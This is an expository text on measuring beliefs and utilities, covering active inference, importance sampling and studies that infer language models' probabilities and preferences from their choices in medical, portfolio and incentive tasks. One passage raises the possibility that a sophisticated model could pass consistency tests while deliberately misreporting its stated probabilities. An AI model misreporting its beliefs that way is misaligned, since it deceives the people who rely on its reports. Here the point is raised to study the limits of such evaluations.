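But the agent must not treat this prior as it treats its other beliefs. If the heating system updated the prior on a week of cold weather, it would come to prefer a cold room. One reader of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* likewise argued that an animal that updated its values like beliefs would wreck them. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), inference leaves the preferences fixed in the standard version of active inference. The agent also needs an ordinary forecast of the temperature,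 so its preferences and its forecast are still separate, even though both are probability distributions.

An active-inference agent scores an action by its expected reward plus the information the action is likely to provide. Kandemir and Çelikok compared this approach with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning method that adds a bonus for uncertainty about an action's value. They proved bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses over time compared with one that already knows its environment.

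With a fixed goal, standard active inference can keep losing reward at a steady rate forever, because the expected information from trying an action shrinks too fast. After 100 tries, the likely error in an estimate has fallen to about a tenth of its original size, but the expected information has fallen to about a hundredth. An agent that was unlucky early on can therefore stop trying the best action while its estimate of that action is still poor. Taking the square root of the information term fixes this, so the total loss grows only with the square root of time. This guarantee is no better than the one for Bayes-UCBVI.

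The comparison changes when an opponent picks a new goal for each round after seeing what the agent has learned. The bonus in Bayes-UCBVI depends on the current goal, and the agent can fail badly on a goal chosen to exploit gaps in its data. The corrected active-inference agent seeks information about how the world works whatever the goal is, and keeps its square-root guarantee. This is a mathematical version of the case for one forecast that serves many users. The active-inference agent's disadvantage is that it can't treat past goals as evidence about the world. In the worst case, facing such an opponent multiplies its loss by about the square root of the number of states, compared with about the fourth root for the best possible agent. With 10,000 states, those factors are about 100 and 10. These are worst-case results for small, idealized environments, so they don't show how either method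 usually performs.

### Importance sampling

A designer can give rare disasters more attention without making a model predict that they are common. Suppose we want to test a home robot that fails to wake people in 10% of fires and gives a false alarm on 20% of nights without a fire. If we simulate 100 ordinary nights, we expect two fires, and there is an 82% chance that we will see no missed fires.

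*Importance sampling* examines the high-stakes cases more often and then corrects for having done so. We can simulate 50 nights with a fire and 50 without. Fires make up 50% of the test but only 2% of real nights, so we give each one a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04. Each night without a fire gets a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. If the test goes as expected, the results are:

| | Number | Utility of each | Weight | Weighted total |
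|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fires | 5 | −1000 | 0.04 | −200 |
| Announced fires | 45 | −100 | 0.04 | −180 |
| False alarms | 10 | −5 | 1.96 | −98 |
| Quiet nights | 40 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 |

The weighted total is −478, and dividing by 100 nights gives −4.78. That is the robot's true expected utility, 0.02 × (−190) + 0.98 × (−1). Without the weights we would have got −95.5, which would be correct only if there were a fire on half of all nights.

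In general, if a case x has probability P(x) and we sample it with probability S(x), then

Σ P(x) × u(x) = Σ S(x) × [P(x) ÷ S(x)] × u(x).

This again trades probability against utility, except that we record the multiplier. When all the utilities have the same sign, estimates are most precise if we sample each case in proportion to its probability times the size of its utility, so we sample a rare case often if its utility is large enough in size.

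The correction distinguishes this approach from cost-weighted training. Autor and colleagues mention that designers sometimes repeat the important cases in the training data instead of weighting the loss. A classifier that sees every positive case ten times learns to predict a probability of 34.5% where the true probability is 5%. Giving each copy a tenth of the weight corrects the prediction to 5%.

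Sometimes we can direct attention without distorting the probabilities. Liu recommends collecting data where the decision is in doubt, which in the two-route example means x between 0 and 2. Choosing which travel conditions to study doesn't change each route's cost under those conditions, so a flexible enough model can learn the costs without correction. We would need the weights only to work out how well the driver does on an average day.

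The weights can't make up for cases that we never sample. If we rarely sample something that is common in reality, a few results get very large weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. Calculating the weights also requires knowing the true probabilities, or at least their ratios to the sampling probabilities.

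## Measuring beliefs and utilities in language models

An engineer who builds a home robot from a fire detector and a table of utilities can look up its probability of fire and its utilities separately. A language model doesn't have these separate parts. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same network generates its forecasts, advice and choices. Researchers therefore have to infer what a model treats as likely and what it treats as important from its answers, much as Mrs Smith had to work from her husband's bets.

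Researchers do have some advantages over Mrs Smith. They can put the same question to a model hundreds of times, and they can ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. With some models they can also read the numbers the network computes just before it answers.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The outcomes were as different as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random number that varies around a fixed average. The probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is then

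Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much its utility varies, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a language model chooses A over B 84% of the time, and B over C 84% of the time. If the square root in the formula is 1 for every pair, A's average utility must be 1 above B's, and B's must be 1 above C's. The formula then predicts the model will choose A over C 98% of the time. If the model chose A over C only 60% of the time, no averages and spreads would fit all three percentages.

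Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. They asked about saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various political policies. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 fits.

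This is good evidence that each model's choices follow a single ranking, but not that the model multiplies utilities by probabilities, because the questions didn't mention probabilities. The fits also mix belief with utility whenever an outcome's value depends on what it leads to, as the value of Broome's swim depended on the risk of cramp. In Jeffrey's terms, the fitted number is a desirability. A model might rank a tax policy highly because it gives great weight to reducing poverty, or because it assigns a high probability to the tax doing so. The ranking would still predict the model's choices if utility varied with the state, but we couldn't tell from it which explanation was right.

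### Lotteries and logits

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of options. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. If two prizes have utilities of 0 and 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. If the model's choices give it 0.7 instead, the gap is 0.3. The researchers reported that these gaps were smaller in more capable models.

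An agent could rank every lottery by expected utility and still fail the test if its choices weren't more consistent when the expected utilities differed more. This is because the fitted utilities get their scale from how consistently a model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's get theirs from gambles.

To interpret the result, we have to assume that the model accepts the probabilities stated in the question. If it does, we can't explain the same choices by changing the probabilities and adjusting the utilities to compensate, because each prize appears with many different stated probabilities. A pass would therefore still be valid if utility depended on the state, as long as each prize's description included the state. The test measures only utilities, not the probability the model would use if the question didn't state one.

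Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured strength of preference more directly. Before producing a token, a language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible token. The probability of each token is proportional to e^(logit ÷ temperature), where *temperature* is a setting that controls how random the output is. If the logit for "A" is 1 higher than the logit for "B" at a temperature of 1, the model is 2.7 times as likely to answer "A" as "B". Buchanan and Foster treated these logits as utilities. For models whose logits are hidden, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

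In one study, twelve models chose between portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Every model was averse to risk, some much more than others. Estimates of risk aversion from these choices also depend on what the model believes. Suppose a model ranks portfolios by expected return minus λ times the variance. It prefers the safer portfolio if 0.05 − 0.01λ is greater than 0.12 − 0.04λ, so λ must be above 2.33. But if the model treats the true variances as half the stated ones, the same choice requires λ to be above 4.67. State-dependent utility would also bias the estimate. If money mattered more to the model in a slump, and the riskier portfolio lost most in a slump, the fitted λ would overstate the model's risk aversion.

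The logits also depended on things that shouldn't matter. Moving a portfolio to a different place in the list could change its score. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. If logits were fixed utilities, the odds of choosing A over B would be the same whatever else was on the list. The models ranked the options fairly consistently, so these shifts mainly affected choices between options that were almost equally good.

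### Do stated probabilities agree with actions?

If a model says that a patient has a 20% chance of heart disease, that number may be unrelated to how it would treat the patient. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for a connection, without assuming any particular utility function, in four medical tasks on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions of each.

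Their first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to make a diagnosis. Suppose a model states a 20% probability of disease for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second have the disease, the 20% is right on average. But the disease was more common among the patients the model diagnosed, so its diagnoses must have used information that the stated probability left out.

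All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small amount. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict the true diagnosis if they knew the model's action as well as its stated probability. Knowing the action reduced the average error by 5% or 6% for both settings of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test is whether actions change in the right direction as the stated probability of illness rises. Each action has one value if the patient is ill and another if the patient is well. As illness becomes more likely, the model should shift towards actions that do relatively better if the patient is ill. The researchers looked for any set of utilities that would make the model's choices fit this pattern. The choices clearly fitted in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six the data were consistent with no shift between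 some levels of probability. Llama 4 Scout's choices about fever moved in the wrong direction.

These tests allow utility to depend on whether the patient is ill, so state-dependent utility can't explain the failures. But for the same reason, passing them wouldn't show that a stated probability was the model's real one. Suppose a model always reports ten times the odds it acts on, like the pneumonia model that reported 34.5% for a probability of 5%. Its reports still put patients in the same order and the same groups, so it does exactly as well on both tests as a model that reports the probability it acts on. Yamin and colleagues accept that a pass would only mean the tests had failed to disprove the report, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

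Yamin and colleagues have to assume that utility doesn't vary with the evidence. Suppose a model states a 20% probability of disease for both older and younger patients, which underestimates the risk for older ones. If it also treats a missed diagnosis as worse in an older patient, it will diagnose disease more often in older patients, who are more likely to have it. Its diagnoses will then help to predict who is ill, even if it uses 20% for everyone. They count this as a failure of the stated belief. They argue that without this assumption, we could explain any behaviour by giving the model a preference for whatever it did in each case.

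The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. For example, if half of all patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% chance of disease and other patients 10%, it should give 20% to a patient whose smoking status isn't given. The models' probabilities typically departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical program that learned from the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily do well here, which fits Joyce's view that the laws of probability are a separate requirement on belief.

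### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

If we take the stated probability as the model's belief, we can work out from its decisions how bad it treats one error as being relative to another. Suppose a model switches from ruling out a disease to diagnosing it when its stated probability reaches 20%. Like the doctor with the same threshold, it must treat a missed case as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the model states 20% but acts on a probability of 5%, the same choice implies a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

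Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to the same models and medical tasks. They estimated the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral, and allowed for some randomness in the choices. They then calculated how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and the estimated costs. They did the same with the costs that each model gave when they asked it directly:

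| | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. A model that nearly always defers, as some did in the basic version of the task, is also easy to match. Even so, the first column shows that the models described their own trade-offs poorly, usually by exaggerating how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

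For the third column, the question included the model's own probability, which it had stated in a separate conversation. The models then deferred less, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose, though neither should have changed if the models were already using that probability. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect.

The researchers also tried to change the costs by stating them in the prompt. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. When they kept the beliefs fixed and refitted the costs after each change, the predicted benefit of the change correlated at 0.91 with the actual benefit, which supports splitting the model's decisions into beliefs and costs. But when they supplied true probabilities and kept the costs fixed, the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when they refitted the costs too, so a prompt that should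 have changed only the model's beliefs also changed its apparent utilities.

These estimates depend on the stated probabilities. Adding random noise to the probabilities made little difference, but this doesn't rule out a consistent distortion, such as reporting odds that are always four times too high. The estimates also assume that the loss from deferring is the same whether or not the patient is ill. Suppose a model rules out disease below 10%, defers between 10% and 50%, and diagnoses disease above 50%. If the loss from a deferral is always 1, these decisions imply losses of 10 for a missed case and 2 for a false alarm, a ratio of 5. If the loss from a deferral is 2 for a patient who is ill and 1 for one who isn't, the same decisions imply losses of 11 and 3, a ratio of about 3.7. This kind of state-dependent utility would therefore change the exact ratios, but not the finding that the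 models' decisions change with the prompt.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

A model with definite beliefs and utilities might choose the best option only some of the time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how reliably it does so with a separate number, α. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). If α is 0, the choice is random, and as α increases, the model chooses the best option more often. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a model with an α of 20 chooses the better one 88% of the time, and one with an α of 50 chooses it 99% of the time.

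Doubling every utility and halving α would leave these choices unchanged, so Helzner set the utility of the worst consequence to 0 and that of the best to 1. He then simulated agents whose beliefs, utilities and α he knew, and tried to recover all three from their choices. He could estimate α fairly well, but beliefs and utilities were much harder because a change in one could almost offset a change in the other.

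Lotteries with stated probabilities can in principle separate belief from utility, because the experimenter supplies the beliefs and only the utilities remain unknown. But when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices with such lotteries, the range of uncertainty about the utilities shrank by only 0.8%. A method that works in principle can therefore still need far more choices than an experiment provides.

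Helzner also tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate, and chose between gambles on urns whose contents were partly unknown. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. As the temperature rose, GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely in both tasks. In the urn task, its α fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to about 52 at 1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend. But in the insurance task, the experiment couldn't reliably have detected an effect as large as GPT-4o's, so the results don't establish a difference between the two models.

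Separating belief from utility here requires each consequence to have the same utility wherever it occurs. In the insurance task, the consequences are that neither, one or both of two investigators agree that a claim needs investigating. If their agreement matters more for a large claim than for a small one, the difference can show up in the fit as a difference in the model's beliefs about the claims. The estimate of α might still be right, but the estimated beliefs would be wrong. Helzner makes a similar point about agents that dislike unknown probabilities, because a fit can make them look like pessimists.

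### Training models to apply given costs

When a user states the costs of each error, we can test whether a model applies those costs to its own beliefs without having to infer its utilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They first asked each model for the probability of an event from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with the costs of a false alarm and a missed case, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

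In one example, a model decides whether to offer support to a student who might drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1%. Suppose the model gives a probability of 5% before it sees the costs, but then gives 30% and offers support. Its decision fits the new probability, but the change was unjustified because the evidence was the same. The researchers therefore measured two errors separately, a change in the stated probability and a decision that doesn't follow from that probability.

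Both errors were common before training. When asked to answer without reasoning, each model made decisions that contradicted the probability in the same response between a quarter and a half of the time. Mentioning the costs also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation.

The researchers then trained each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Users can change the costs because this method, unlike training with weighted errors, keeps them out of the prediction. The shift in stated probability fell to between 2 and 12 points in models that answered directly. Models that wrote out the calculation applied the costs more accurately, and the three best made the wrong decision in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs appeared in a familiar form.

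The skill transferred well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole type of description, such as bets or insurance, models that answered directly still got 16% to 43% of their decisions wrong. The models also learned to notice when the researchers had replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long the support would take. Before training, models that answered directly were right about what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time.

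The training works even when utility varies with the state, because the costs can differ between a student who drops out and one who doesn't. It relies on the assumption that the probability a model gives without seeing any costs is its belief. But it doesn't make that probability accurate or show what the model would treat as important if nobody stated the costs.

### Offering models what they prefer

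If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, the model might work harder for an outcome with a higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged pairs of texts without being told which outcome went with which text.

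The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

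A high-utility outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work over 8,400 pairs. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay changed this. Asking for more effort clearly improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we shouldn't treat a coherent ranking as evidence of a desire that motivates behaviour in other settings. But in expected utility theory, the benefit of working harder is the increase in the probability of winning multiplied by the importance of the prize. If a model treats the competition as fictional, or expects extra effort to make no difference to the result, this product is zero however much it values the prize. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't care about the outcome from one that doesn't believe the offer.

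The harmful outcomes count against the second explanation, because they made the work worse and so must have had some influence. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a model could respond to the harmful words without believing that anyone would fund the project. Asking each model how likely the sponsor was to pay, and how much its chance of winning would improve with extra effort, would be a better test.

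The observation that the writing didn't improve doesn't depend on whether utility varies with the state. If utility does vary, the observation is easier to reconcile with the fitted utilities, because a model could value an outcome in a survey but not as a prize. But the fitted utilities would then be little help in predicting what the model would do outside the survey.

### Preferences or effects of the prompt?

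The best evidence that these fits capture real preferences is that they predict choices outside the data used to make them. Some predictions also carry over to new situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which a player's own interests can conflict with those of the group or the environment. They estimated the weight each language model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The behavioural models they fitted in one game kept some of their predictive value in the others. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which language models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals to help.

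But when Abels and colleagues gave the language models 15 standard tests of social preferences, the results didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games. The estimates from the games also depend on the researchers' assumptions about how the model expected its partner to behave. A player may contribute to a shared fund because it values the other player's payoff, or because it expects the other player to return the favour.

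The prompt also seems to explain the shifts in the portfolios' scores and in the apparent penalty for deferring a diagnosis. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a preference is a lasting feature of a model that explains its behaviour in many settings. They are less of a problem if a preference only summarises how the model chooses in one kind of task, but then we need to measure it again for each new task.

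The evidence is stronger for the order of a model's preferences than for their strength. Expected utility needs both, which is why the household's ranking of the four histories wasn't enough to decide whether the robot should wake anyone. If rewording a question can change the strength of a model's preferences, a ranking that predicts 94% of its choices between guaranteed outcomes may still not predict its choices when the outcomes are uncertain.
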